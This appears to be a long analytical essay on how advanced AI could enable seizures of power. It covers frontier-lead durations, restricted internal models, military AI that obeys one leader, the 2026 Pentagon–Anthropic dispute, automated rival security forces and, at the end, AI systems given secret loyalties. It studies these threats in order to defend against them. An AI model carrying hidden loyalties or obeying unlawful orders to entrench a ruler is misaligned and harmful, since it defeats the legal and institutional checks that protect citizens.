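OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and 16 more models had taken the lead by June 2026. Epoch AI found that these 17 models held the lead for a median of about seven weeks, and none held it for a hundred days.

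The count overstates how often the lead passed from one company to another because it counts models. For example, OpenAI's o1-mini was replaced in the lead by o1, and together they kept the company in front for 194 days. Epoch AI also counts any rise in the top score, however small, as a change of leader. GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 were 0.3 points apart, which is about a week of progress and far less than the uncertainty in either score. Even a 194-day lead is short, though, for someone who must wait for an army to automate before trying to seize power.

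Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also limit exclusivity because no company or president can withdraw them from a legislature or an opposition party. Epoch AI found that the best open models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months from January to late May 2026, compared with three months in an earlier study covering 2023 to October 2025. The four-month figure counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed model once the closed model is no longer significantly better. If the open model must score higher, the lag is six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, which also comes to a little over six months at a rate of progress of 15 points a year.

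Open models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI. A plotter who relied on one fixed capability would therefore have to use it soon or lose the advantage.

All these figures leave out the systems that matter most here, because a model needs enough public test results to get a score, and companies sometimes hold back their best models for safety or commercial reasons. For example, Epoch AI's table lists an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview without a score. Davidson and colleagues also note that companies use new models internally for months before releasing them. If a company does this for three months, an open model four months behind its public system is seven months behind the one its staff are using.

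### What a four-month lead is worth

At the recent pace, four months of progress is 15 × 4/12 = 5 index points. Now suppose that automated research lets the leader progress ten times as fast, while a follower four months behind continues at the old pace. After t months, the gap in months of old-pace progress is

4 + 10t − t = 4 + 9t.

The gap is equivalent to 13 months of progress after one month and 40 months of progress, or 50 index points, after four months. By comparison, GPT-4 and GPT-5.5 Pro, which were released three years apart, differ by about 33 points on Epoch AI's figures.

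After four months, the follower reaches the level at which the leader sped up. If it can then speed up too, the gap stops growing. The follower is still only four months behind, but those four months now amount to 40 months of progress at the earlier pace.

If both companies speed up on the same day, the follower stays behind by the amount of progress that took four months at the old pace, and it can now make that progress in about twelve days. The danger therefore comes from a leader that speeds up before the follower does.

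For that to happen, the leader has to keep its research system away from competitors. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that automated research creates a "winner takes all" dynamic, and that companies may cut back outside release to protect their lead. Some of the most advanced systems might never leave the company that built them. But developers also want revenue, and in September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable broadly deployed model according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Competitors who can buy a system can use it for research unless its maker blocks that use.

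The speed-up also has to arrive abruptly, because if it builds gradually over several years, a follower four months behind will already have most of it. And it has to last for months without being slowed by a shortage of something AI labour can't supply, such as chips for experiments. The lead-time example assumes all of this, so a gain of forty months is the leader's best case.

### How much research AI does now

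In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures.

By Amdahl's law, if AI makes a share p of the work instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job goes 1/(1 − p) times as fast. At 26%, that is only 1.35 times as fast, and for a tenfold speed-up AI would have to do 90% of the work. Anthropic has already run into this limit. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the constraint as Claude writes more of the code.

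The figure of 1.35 may be too high, because the work Claude leads still takes time, or too low, because Claude also helps with work that people lead. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, raised the second possibility about an earlier Anthropic report. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticizes Anthropic's argument for overlooking a substantial acceleration before full automation. The review, which covers models up to Claude Opus 4.6, also questions the use of staff surveys as evidence, because people find it hard to give calibrated answers. Ratings by a company's own models aren't obviously better evidence than answers from its staff.

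### Fewer people inside the company

Many employees of AI companies can use "helpful-only" models, which have few of the safeguards in the public versions. Davidson and colleagues expect fewer employees to have access as the models become more dangerous. A chief executive might exempt himself from the restrictions and from monitoring, arguing that they slow his work or create legal liability. A head of state could claim the same exemption on national security grounds. An executive could also assign more chips to his own projects.

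The main reason for a company to give its researchers access to its best models is that they need them to build the next ones. Once AI does that work, the company can lock them out. In one scenario Anthropic has described, according to The Decoder, people keep control of the direction of research while companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or 100,000. Anthropic believes it is on this path. Someone plotting to seize power would find it far easier to select or deceive 100 colleagues than 10,000.

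The change has begun in oversight work too. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave other models a significant role in supervising Astra's training. Companies are thus giving AI some of the jobs in which an employee might notice that an executive had obtained private access, though none of this evidence shows that an executive has done so.

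Outsiders might not notice either. When Davidson and colleagues wrote in April 2025, no law required companies to disclose what their internal models could do. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts in the United States and the European Union and found that "deploy" could in most cases cover more than public or commercial release. Regulators might therefore have authority over internal systems without a new statute, if courts accepted that reading.

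### Mythos and Astra

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general sale because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic instead gave access through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions over 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic later invited about 150 more, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*.

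While Anthropic was restricting Mythos, OpenAI opened GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for defensive security work, to thousands of developers, Neowin reports. "Democratizing" access to cyber defence was one of the five pillars of OpenAI's plan that spring, according to Dataconomy (2026). But in September the company limited the advanced cyber functions of Astra, the first model it rated "Critical" for cyber capability, to a small group of testers. They include the US government and companies that OpenAI declined to name, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI plans to widen access for defenders later.

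The two companies had disagreed about access, but both restricted it once they judged a capability dangerous enough, much as Davidson and colleagues had predicted. Neither restriction comes close to giving one person exclusive access. The roughly 200 organizations with access are a large group for a conspiracy, and Google, one of the first to get Mythos Preview, competes with Anthropic at the frontier. OpenAI also put the rest of Astra on general sale within days.

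An AI system reserved for a few users may differ from a public one only in its safeguards. According to *How to Use Claude Mythos*, a page on the personal website mythos.one, Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5.1, which anyone can buy, and Claude Mythos 5.1, which only vetted organizations can use, as the same model with different safeguards. If so, anyone with authority over the safeguards could give themselves the unrestricted version without training a new model.

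Who gets access also matters. Glasswing's launch partners are technology companies, a bank and a software foundation, which makes sense for a programme that repairs software. But they include no legislature, court or election authority, and those bodies would need comparable AI to resist a president whose agencies had the full version.

### The restriction dilemma

A developer may withhold a dangerous capability because a public release would also give it to criminals and hostile states. But withholding it leaves a few insiders with an advantage that nobody outside can match. Measures against misuse by outsiders can thus create the exclusive access that a plotter needs.

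The main argument for restricting access is that it gives defenders time. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, supported the limits on Mythos because the software industry needed time to prepare. Defenders seem to have used that time. In June 2026, 21 notable organizations disclosed about 1,500 serious software flaws, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The timing suggests that AI found many of these flaws, but it doesn't show how many of them attackers would have found first under a general release. Each repaired flaw is also one that a plotter inside the company or the government can no longer exploit.

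Wide access, however, gives auditors and opposition parties systems as good as those of the people they have to check. Restrictions can also hinder defenders. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that Astra's safeguards will sometimes slow or stop legitimate security work. If open models catch up within months, withholding a capability only delays its misuse by outsiders, and insiders have their greatest advantage during that delay.

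Faster progress would make this trade-off worse. With a four-month lag, restricting access gives defenders four months to prepare, however fast research moves. But if only the insiders work ten times as fast, their advantage over those months grows from four months of progress to forty. Defenders could keep up only if they had the new systems too.

AI companies have so far said more about misuse by outsiders than about misuse by their own people. OpenAI's safeguards for its model Astra address malicious users and unauthorized actions by the model. OpenAI notes that the model could act without authorization both inside and outside the company, but it doesn't discuss executives who misuse their own access.

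Davidson and colleagues recommend a middle option between general release and secrecy, in which capabilities are shared with several independent groups. Stix and colleagues focus on controls inside the company. They propose giving staff different levels of access, having a board and a technical team oversee internal use, and reporting on internal systems to cleared employees and government agencies. These reports could expose a chief executive who had gathered too much power, but would be less effective against a president, who may control the agencies that receive them.

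Davidson and colleagues therefore want both the legislature and the executive to have their own technical experts. Glasswing suggests that a company can share a model with such people without releasing it to everyone. Anthropic was willing to trust about 200 organizations with Mythos Preview, and it could give a parliament's security staff access too.

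## AI in armies and governments that obeys one leader

Unlike a group relying on a lead in AI capability, a leader whose soldiers and officials are AI systems that put his orders above the law would not have to seize power before competitors caught up.

### What a refusal can stop

In February 1986 President Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines claimed to have won an election that most observers considered fraudulent. His defence minister and a senior general broke with him and shut themselves in two military camps in Manila, while huge crowds gathered outside. Marcos still commanded most of the army. But helicopter crews ordered to attack the rebels instead landed in their camp and joined them. Colonel Braulio Balbas, whose marines had artillery aimed at the camp, received repeated orders to fire but kept answering that he was still positioning his guns. Marcos fled the country on 25 February.

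Balbas did not have to defy anyone openly. He only had to stall, and a ruler often can't tell stalling from real difficulty.

An army that replaces gunners with an AI system has to decide in advance which orders the system will obey. Someone specifies whose commands rank highest, what makes an order illegal, and whether the system may refuse illegal orders. Engineers then train and test the system against that specification. Whoever controls the specification therefore decides in advance, for every unit, whether an order will be obeyed, which each officer used to decide for himself when the order came.

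Suppose an unlawful order has to pass through ten officers, each with a 90% chance of carrying it out. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten comply is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If AI systems that always comply replace nine of them, the chance rises to 90%. The first figure is only a rough guide, because real officers watch one another and don't decide independently. Copies of one AI model are even less independent, and ten thousand of them will tend to respond to the same order in the same way. A specification that reliably made them refuse unlawful orders could therefore protect a state better than any officer corps, but without one the state could have no protection at all.

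Cost may push armies and ministries to replace people with machines. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, and could cost less than $1 with mass production. They add that robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at all tasks.

### Obedience without a plot

Davidson and colleagues illustrate singular loyalty with three cases, each of which goes wrong in a different way. In an AI company, managers replace senior engineers with a system that follows any legal instruction. Some engineers want ethical limits as well, but management successfully argues that these would harm productivity. The system will then carry out unethical instructions that no law forbids, possibly including one to build a hidden loyalty into its successor. In an army, robots must obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody has specified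 which takes priority. In the third case, a president automates the civil service and openly puts his own orders above the law, and the courts allow it.

Military AI could be built to obey one leader even if nobody in the army or the company that builds it wants a coup. A head of state is often also the formal head of the armed forces, so when he asks for military AI that obeys him, he seems to be asking only for the obedience that soldiers already give. Obedient systems also serve his everyday aims, so he may want them even if he never considers staying in office illegally.

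A legal check is also hard to specify. One court may find an order legal and another illegal, or the order may be legal only if the facts are as the commander describes them, which a drone over a city may be unable to verify. According to Davidson and colleagues, today's military AI only follows instructions, and its human operators are responsible for keeping within the law. An army that removed the operators and changed nothing else would therefore lose the legal check, even if nobody had decided to abolish it. Davidson and colleagues expect people to be reluctant to let a machine overrule a general on the law. They also warn that a general could use AI to draft a justification that the machine would accept.

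Rivalry leaves less time to settle such questions. In January 2026, the US Defense Department adopted an AI strategy that puts speed first. The strategy creates a Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement that slows the delivery of AI, unless a statute imposes it, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. If that description is right, the board could waive a rule about whose orders a military system obeys, unless Congress had made the rule law.

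### Two orders, two legal opinions

Suppose a country has automated the brigade that guards its capital. One Friday, after a bombing, the president declares an emergency and orders the brigade to close the parliament building. His justice minister certifies that emergency law allows this. That evening, 140 of the 250 members meet in a hotel, vote to end the emergency, and order the brigade to reopen the building and protect them. Their counsel certifies that the vote binds the president immediately. The justice minister replies that a vote outside the chamber has no effect. The constitutional court can't sit before Monday.

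An AI brigade that obeys the commander-in-chief would keep the legislature closed for a president attempting a self-coup, giving him time to arrest legislators and present the judges with a settled outcome. The same rule makes a coup by colonels harder, because they can't turn the brigade against him. The usual coup counts leave out self-coups, so a country with such an army might look safer in the statistics than it was. In war this is the most useful design, because orders come quickly and from one source.

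If the brigade obeys the courts, it has no ruling to follow until Monday, so until then it does whatever its designers chose as the default. If they told it to restore the arrangement that existed before the disputed orders, it reopens parliament, and the president needs the judges' consent to close it again. This protects the legislature only as long as the judges are independent. A president who had already packed the court would get a favourable judgment and control of the brigade. Abroad, obeying the courts would be a serious handicap, because a commander under fire can't wait for a hearing and an injunction could halt an offensive. The designers could limit the courts' authority to force used at home, but the president might then claim that the members in the hotel were agents of a foreign enemy.

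The brigade could also stop whenever its orders conflict. The president then couldn't use it to close parliament, and parliament couldn't use it to keep out his bodyguards. This rule defeats a plotter who depends on the brigade but helps one who has a few hundred armed men of his own. He may want a legal dispute, because one dubious legal opinion would stop the strongest unit in the city. A foreign enemy could also try to create conflicting orders, so an army would probably not accept this rule for its fighting units.

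In this example, a brigade offers the best protection if it obeys independent courts at home and restores the earlier arrangement until the courts rule. A president would still have good reason to capture the courts first. Davidson and colleagues want military systems to go further and sometimes refuse orders that a commander insists are legal. That would restore something like the discretion Balbas had, but it would also mean trusting a machine's judgement when lawyers disagree. Using several suppliers and separate commands would at least prevent one bad specification from determining how the whole army responds.

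### What armies and agencies use in 2026

Weapons that attack without a human decision on each target have existed for decades, but they do narrow jobs. The Phalanx gun on warships, for example, can track and shoot at incoming missiles once its crew has switched it to automatic. Amodei (2026) notes in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that armies in Ukraine use partially autonomous weapons. Partially autonomous drones could kill people in a ministry, but they could not occupy the building or run the ministry.

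US policy does not require a person to approve every strike. The Defense Department's January 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander who used that judgement to close a legislature would meet this requirement, though he would break the law. The directive is department policy, so a defence secretary can rewrite it without Congress.

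Language models have spread much faster than autonomous weapons. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, says his company was the first to put a frontier model on the US government's classified networks, and lists intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among its uses. GenAI.mil launched in December 2025 and offers generative AI to the US Defense Department's three million personnel, GovCIO Media reports. The department has also planned to use Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, on classified and unclassified networks, according to Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*.

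These models analyse and advise, while people still make the decisions and carry the weapons. AI loyal to one leader would be dangerous if governments depended on AI to use force, but they do not yet. The models do make the same few suppliers important to many offices, and in 2026 the US government disagreed publicly with one supplier over who may limit how its models are used.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

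The facts of the dispute are mostly uncontested, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the Defense Department told Anthropic to remove all limits on the department's use of Claude and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would either designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

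Anthropic refused. In a social media post on 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Several agencies began to comply the same day, and the Treasury, the Department of Health and Human Services and others followed within about a week. Hegseth issued the formal designation in early March.

Amodei argued that frontier AI was too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, though he accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to defence. Without proper oversight, he said, they could not be relied on to exercise the critical judgement that professional troops do. On surveillance, he noted that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. AI can assemble these records into a detailed picture of the life of every person in the population. A leader could use this capability to identify his opponents,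 and the surveillance could be legal.

The government's main argument is about accountability. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, says a supplier can't become embedded in military systems and keep a "private veto over lawful operations". Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, also feared that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. He cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned Claude's use in an operation.

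The evidence for sabotage was weak. No one disputed in the California district court that, once the department has deployed a model, Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or see what the department asks it. Amodei had also told the department that he had no objection to the operation in question. Hegseth's two threats were hard to reconcile, since one implied that Claude endangered national security and the other that national security depended on it.

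Two courts then reached different results, because Hegseth had used two statutes. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the designation under the narrower one, finding that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority read the statute to cover anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. The majority held that Anthropic fell under the statute because it shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the law was aimed at deception and did not cover a contractor who openly enforced limits on use. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same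 choice between agreeing and being labelled a threat.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed three major rulings in the executive's favour since 2018. The designation still stood on 20 November, when Michael said on television that the department was not using Claude for "war activities" (Freedom Bunker, 2026, *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*). He also said Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, restrictions much broader than the two limits described in the California order.

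Neither limit was a rule against coups, and neither would have stopped one by itself. Both existed only in a contract that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing, and a president ready to break the constitution would be unlikely to follow its terms. A refusal trained into the model would be harder to ignore. Davidson and colleagues recommend rules against helping with coups both in government contracts and in the documents that specify how a model should behave. But the appeals court's majority treated a supplier's ability to train such limits into a model as part of the security risk. If that interpretation stands, a company could lose its military business because its model refused an order that the executive considered lawful.

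The government still has good reason to object to a private veto, because nobody elected the heads of AI companies and they are among the people who might seize power. An "any lawful use" clause would keep the law above the leader, but people can disagree about what is lawful. In the dispute over the parliament building, each side had a legal opinion. If the clause let the executive's lawyers decide what was lawful, it would work much like a rule to obey the president. Congress could specify by statute which orders military AI must refuse, so that neither the president nor the supplier would choose alone.

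### Would an army field such a system?

Armies' caution about weapons they can't control protects better against malfunction than against obedience to the wrong person, though it is a good reason to doubt that they will let AI use force. A system loyal only to its commander would seem to that commander to be under excellent control. An army that tested for unreliability might reject a robot that fired at the wrong building but accept one that obeyed every order from the president.

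Lindsay argues in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* that commercial AI succeeds because stable institutions supply it with plentiful data, frequent opportunities for training and the rule of law. War is rare, confusing and lawless, so the same methods may fail there. He also doubts that machines simply replace people. Cars replaced carriages, but they also created work for road builders, mechanics and petrol station staff. If military AI develops similarly, it will create new jobs for people who maintain, supply and correct it, and some of them could refuse to do that work.

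His main historical example is David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned from an advisory panel on Ronald Reagan's missile-defence programme in the 1980s. Parnas argued that nobody could test the software under realistic conditions before the one time it had to work. Military software normally becomes reliable through repairs in the field, and programmers had flown by helicopter to navy ships to make them. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs.

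A coup resembles Parnas's missile war in some ways. It is rare, the opponents improvise, and a full rehearsal might expose the plot. But its setting is much more orderly than a battlefield. The streets of a capital are mapped, the networks work, and the plotters know where the legislature meets. Lindsay expects armies to use AI more in institutionalised settings, and guarding buildings or watching crowds at home fits that description better than fighting a foreign army. His argument is therefore stronger against robot armies in general than against robots that guard a leader at home.

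In reply to doubts about full automation, Davidson and colleagues point out that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions, provided the plotters kept other forces from intervening. An army could remain mostly human and still have enough automated units for an attempt. Much depends on that condition, though. In Singh's account, small forces won because other officers expected them to win and stood aside. Robots might strengthen that expectation, since everyone would know they would not lose their nerve. But they might also unite the human majority of the army against a leader who had shown that he could do without soldiers.

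Robots with full batteries could hold a parliament building for a night without the maintenance workers Lindsay mentions, but they would need those workers to hold a country for a year.

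## Rival security forces when forces are automated

Rulers have rarely relied on a single army to keep them in power. Coup-proofing covers everything they do to discourage coups or make them fail. They rotate commanders, purge rivals, promote loyal officers over able ones and stop units from training together. Some also spend generously on the army, but *Coup-Proofing and Civil War* (Sudduth 2016) reviews studies that link better-funded armies to more successful coups.

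Counterbalancing, one of the most common measures against coups, means keeping several armed forces under separate command so that each can resist a coup by another. The extra force may be a presidential guard, a militarized police or a militia. In Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*, the political scientist Erica De Bruin says this force must report to the regime through a chain of command separate from the army's and have access to the places that plotters would try to seize.

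A state could organize machines in the same way, with several robot forces built by different makers and led by different commanders. Whether that would stop a coup depends on why counterbalancing works with human forces.

### How rival forces stop coups

*Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin, 2018) combined data on security forces across countries with case studies of sixteen coup attempts. Attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalanced the military with rival security forces. But those rulers did not face fewer attempts, and the odds of an attempt rose in the year after a ruler created a new force. De Bruin's later book, which she describes in *6+1 Questions* (2021), covers 110 countries over fifty years and reaches the same conclusions.

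Whether a ruler gains on balance depends on the size of the two effects. As an invented example, suppose he faces a 4% chance each year of an attempt to remove him, and half of all attempts succeed, so his yearly risk of losing office is 2%. If a new guard cuts the success rate to 30%, he is safer as long as the yearly chance of an attempt stays below about 6.7% (2% ÷ 0.3). He might also accept a higher risk for one year in return for a lasting fall in the success rate.

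Rival forces could stop a coup because their commanders seldom meet and may be unable to agree on a plot, or because some soldiers may fight back. De Bruin's cases, twelve failed coups and four successful ones, mostly support the second explanation, according to The Strategy Bridge's *Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*. Members of a presidential guard have reason to resist because they expect new rulers to disband them, since the ousted leader could use the guard to return. The plotters can promise to keep the guard, but its members have little reason to believe them.

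This changes the coordination game that Singh described. In the earlier example, each of ten commanders joined a coup only if he expected at least five others to join. If five of the ten will resist whatever happens, each of the remaining five can expect at most four others to join, so the coup fails even if every radio station announces that it has succeeded.

The kind of force seems to matter. New militias and intelligence services raised the risk of a coup attempt in the following year, while new presidential guards and militarized police had no statistically significant effect. The case studies fit this only partly. Sierra Leone and Cuba created paramilitary police, and their rulers stayed in power. Mali's army overthrew the president in 1968 after the creation of a militia, and Ghana's army did the same in 1966 after the creation of a presidential guard.

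De Bruin also can't rule out that rulers create new forces because they sense a plot, in which case the coup attempt that follows may have been coming anyway. Other researchers have found different patterns. Sudduth describes one study in which countries whose paramilitary forces were large relative to the army had fewer coup attempts and fewer successful coups, while the number of separate forces made no difference. Another study found no link between counterbalancing and coup success. Gutmann, a University of Hamburg academic whose own work left him unimpressed by counterbalancing, wants to see how De Bruin's results on coup success change with other measures. Her data do, however, record who supervises each force and where it deploys, which should matter if the theory is right.

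De Bruin studied traditional military coups in countries with weaker norms against them than the United States has. She left out self-coups. In most of her cases the rival forces answered to the ruler, so they protected him from the army but did not guard against him violating the constitution.

### The guardianship dilemma

A force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove him, but weakening it exposes him to invaders and rebels. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma, and counterbalancing is one response to it. Saddam Hussein chose to weaken his army by promoting officers for loyalty, sometimes punishing competent ones, and restricting training and communication among commanders. Sudduth cites research that attributes Iraq's poor performance against Iran in the 1980s and in the Gulf War to these measures.

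A chapter of McMahon's *Protecting the State* (2015), written with Branislav Slantchev, disputes the usual version of the dilemma. Officers who overthrow a government in wartime must then face its enemy themselves. In the chapter's model, a grave threat that everyone recognizes therefore makes the army more loyal, and the ruler can safely strengthen it. Coups become likely when the ruler and the generals disagree about how grave the threat is, because the ruler may then misjudge how much reason the generals have to stay loyal.

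An army can also bring down a ruler by choosing not to stop an uprising. In *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, Paine (2022) argues that dictators fear competent armies mainly for this reason. Such an army often survives a change of regime intact, so it has little reason to save the ruler unless the rebels threaten the whole elite. Soldiers whose position depends on the ruler personally have more to lose if the ruler falls. In a related working paper, *Crafting the Dictator's Military*, Paine concludes that these soldiers have considerably stronger incentives than professional soldiers to put down uprisings that fall short of revolution.

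De Bruin and Paine study different threats but explain loyalty in much the same way. Soldiers fight for a ruler when they expect to lose their own positions if he falls.

### Machines with nothing to lose

Robots have no career or pension to lose when a government falls, and no loyalty to a commander who has been removed, so an automated rival force will resist a coup only if someone designs it to. The designers have to decide what counts as a coup, who may declare that one has begun, and how much force the machines may use before anyone confirms it. If they decide none of this, the force will obey whoever can issue valid commands, and plotters who capture the command system will control it.

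Designers might build a substitute for self-interest into automated forces. *Safety Cases* (2024), which is about AI systems that might seize control themselves, proposes rewarding some systems for reporting others' misconduct and training them to have different goals, so that they have less reason to collude.

Machines also don't resent a rival force, so one source of new coup attempts would disappear once automation was complete. Until then, resentment could grow, because officers who dislike a presidential guard will probably dislike a robot army that replaces them even more, and they would have a reason to act while they still had troops. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) similarly argues that dictators who divide their armed forces face a significant risk of military retaliation, and that their success depends heavily on timing.

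Building forces to resist coups may also raise the risk of civil war. De Bruin found that coup attempts were more likely to grow into civil wars where a counterweight existed. The Dominican Republic had a bloodless coup in 1963, but an attempt in 1965 turned into a civil war. Two automated forces that each classified the other as the plotters' army would hold back, as Singh found human officers did, only if their designers had programmed them to.

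A perfectly loyal machine force would end the guardianship dilemma. The ruler could make it as strong as he liked without fearing a coup, and it would not refuse to act against mass protests. In a chapter on Iraq, McMahon similarly argues that a ruler needn't limit the power of human soldiers who are politically reliable. A loyal machine force would protect a lawful government against plotters, but it would also remove the check that soldiers now place on the government. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that an army and police of loyal drones and robots could suppress uprisings and entrench a dictator's power.

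A ruler with an automated force would probably still face the dilemma, but with engineers instead of generals. The people who build, update and repair the machines could turn the force against him. They are far fewer than the generals and may work for a private company.

### Four forces, one flaw

Suppose a capital has four automated forces: an army brigade, a presidential guard, a militarized police and a unit that protects parliament. A plotter has a 0.2 chance of capturing each. If the four chances are independent, his chance of capturing all of them is

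0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0016, or one in 625.

If all four forces run software from one supplier and can be captured only through a single flaw in it, finding that flaw lets the plotter capture all four. His chance of capturing them all is then 0.2, which is 125 times as high as if he had an independent 0.2 chance of capturing each one.

| Forces captured | Independent systems | One shared flaw |
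|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0% | 80% |
| One | 41.0% | 0% |
| Two | 15.4% | 0% |
| Three | 2.6% | 0% |
| Four | 0.16% | 20% |

Real systems would fall somewhere between these columns, but even a small chance of a shared weakness can account for most of the risk that a plotter captures every force. Suppose he has a 5% chance of finding a flaw common to all four, and separate weaknesses raise his total chance against each force to 20%, as before. His chance of capturing all four is then about 5.1%, or 32 times what it would be if the forces' weaknesses were independent. Adding a fifth force with the same common flaw would lower his chance of capturing them all only to about 5.0%.

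The table also shows a drawback of variety. With independent systems, the plotter has a 59% chance of capturing at least one force, compared with 20% when the forces share a flaw. If one force is enough to seize the capital while the others wait for orders, separate suppliers make his job easier. Variety protects the state only if the forces he hasn't captured will fight or at least block him, which again depends on whether somebody has designed them to resist.

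The example is simplified. The forces are unlikely to be equally strong, so a plotter can choose the weakest and use it against the next. A failed attempt on one force may also alert the other three, which would help the defenders. Most importantly, the calculation assumes an outsider who has to capture the forces. A president who lawfully commands all four doesn't need to capture them, and having four suppliers won't stop him if every system puts his orders first.

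### Several suppliers

Buying from several companies is the obvious way to keep rival automated forces from sharing a flaw. It would also force dishonest executives to collude, as Davidson pointed out when he compared AI companies with arms manufacturers.

Systems from different companies can still share weaknesses. According to *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026), states remain legally accountable for military action but increasingly rely on commercial companies for models, computing power, data infrastructure and interfaces. Two models from rival companies might run in the same data centre and receive orders through the same interface. Whoever controlled that interface could then send false orders to both. To approach the independent column of the table, an army would have to separate its forces at every level, from models to interfaces, and only a few companies can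 supply the most capable models.

*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* proposes a design in which the state keeps the authority to decide and can replace a supplier's model. This would weaken a company that tried to use its position against the government. It could also let a president replace a model that refused unlawful orders with a more obedient one. Running several systems side by side makes that harder, provided the president can't change them all at once.

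Another objection to counterbalancing is that it weakens an army by diverting resources from it, as Powell (2014) argues in *Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force*. Automation would reduce this cost less than one might expect from the low price of copying a finished program, because separately developed and tested systems are still expensive.

### Divided command

Rival forces can restrain the head of state as well as the army only if at least one of them answers to someone other than the head of state. Parliament might command the unit that guards its building, for example. The state could also require two authorities to approve any use of automated force inside the country. Anyone plotting a coup, including a president planning a self-coup, would then need approval from both.

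Armies have good reasons to dislike such arrangements. Sudduth explains that rival forces fight badly together when they rarely train or communicate with each other. She cites a study of wars between 1965 and 1999 in which attackers who did more coup-proofing than their opponents lost more soldiers for each defender they killed. Powell (2017) adds in *Leader Survival Strategies* that the harm is greatest when a ruler won't send his protective forces away from the capital. Machines could exchange information faster than rival officers do, but they would need a common network, which could carry the same false order to every force.

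The delay caused by joint approval is harder to fix. If two people must approve each action, a defence against incoming missiles may be too slow to work. Air defence could keep a single commander, because missile batteries can't occupy government buildings. A rival force that is slow to act might also fail to stop a coup. Stix and colleagues list paralysing a state's defences before resistance can mobilize as one way to carry out a coup with AI. Parliament's guard would therefore need standing permission to defend the building, with joint approval required only for sending forces against other institutions.

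A state could also keep one of its forces human. If those soldiers expected a ruler with a robot army to dismiss them, they would have the same motive to resist that De Bruin found in presidential guards. They would still need weapons that worked against the robots and communications that the ruler couldn't switch off.

Governments may not want to pay for rival automated forces. Leaders usually divide their forces when they fear a coup, and Sudduth contrasts Saddam's Iraq with North Vietnam, whose leaders felt safe and relaxed their control over the army. The leaders of a stable democracy that automates its army would probably feel safe too. The head of state would have little reason to divide command voluntarily, so the legislature would have to require it before robots replaced the soldiers.

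## AI systems with secret loyalties

Rival forces and divided command protect a state only if each AI system serves the authority it appears to serve, which a system with a secret loyalty does not. Someone has deliberately given such a system a disposition to advance a particular actor's interests, and the people who run, audit or use it don't know. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues, 2026) calls that actor the principal, which might be a hostile state or an executive of an AI company.

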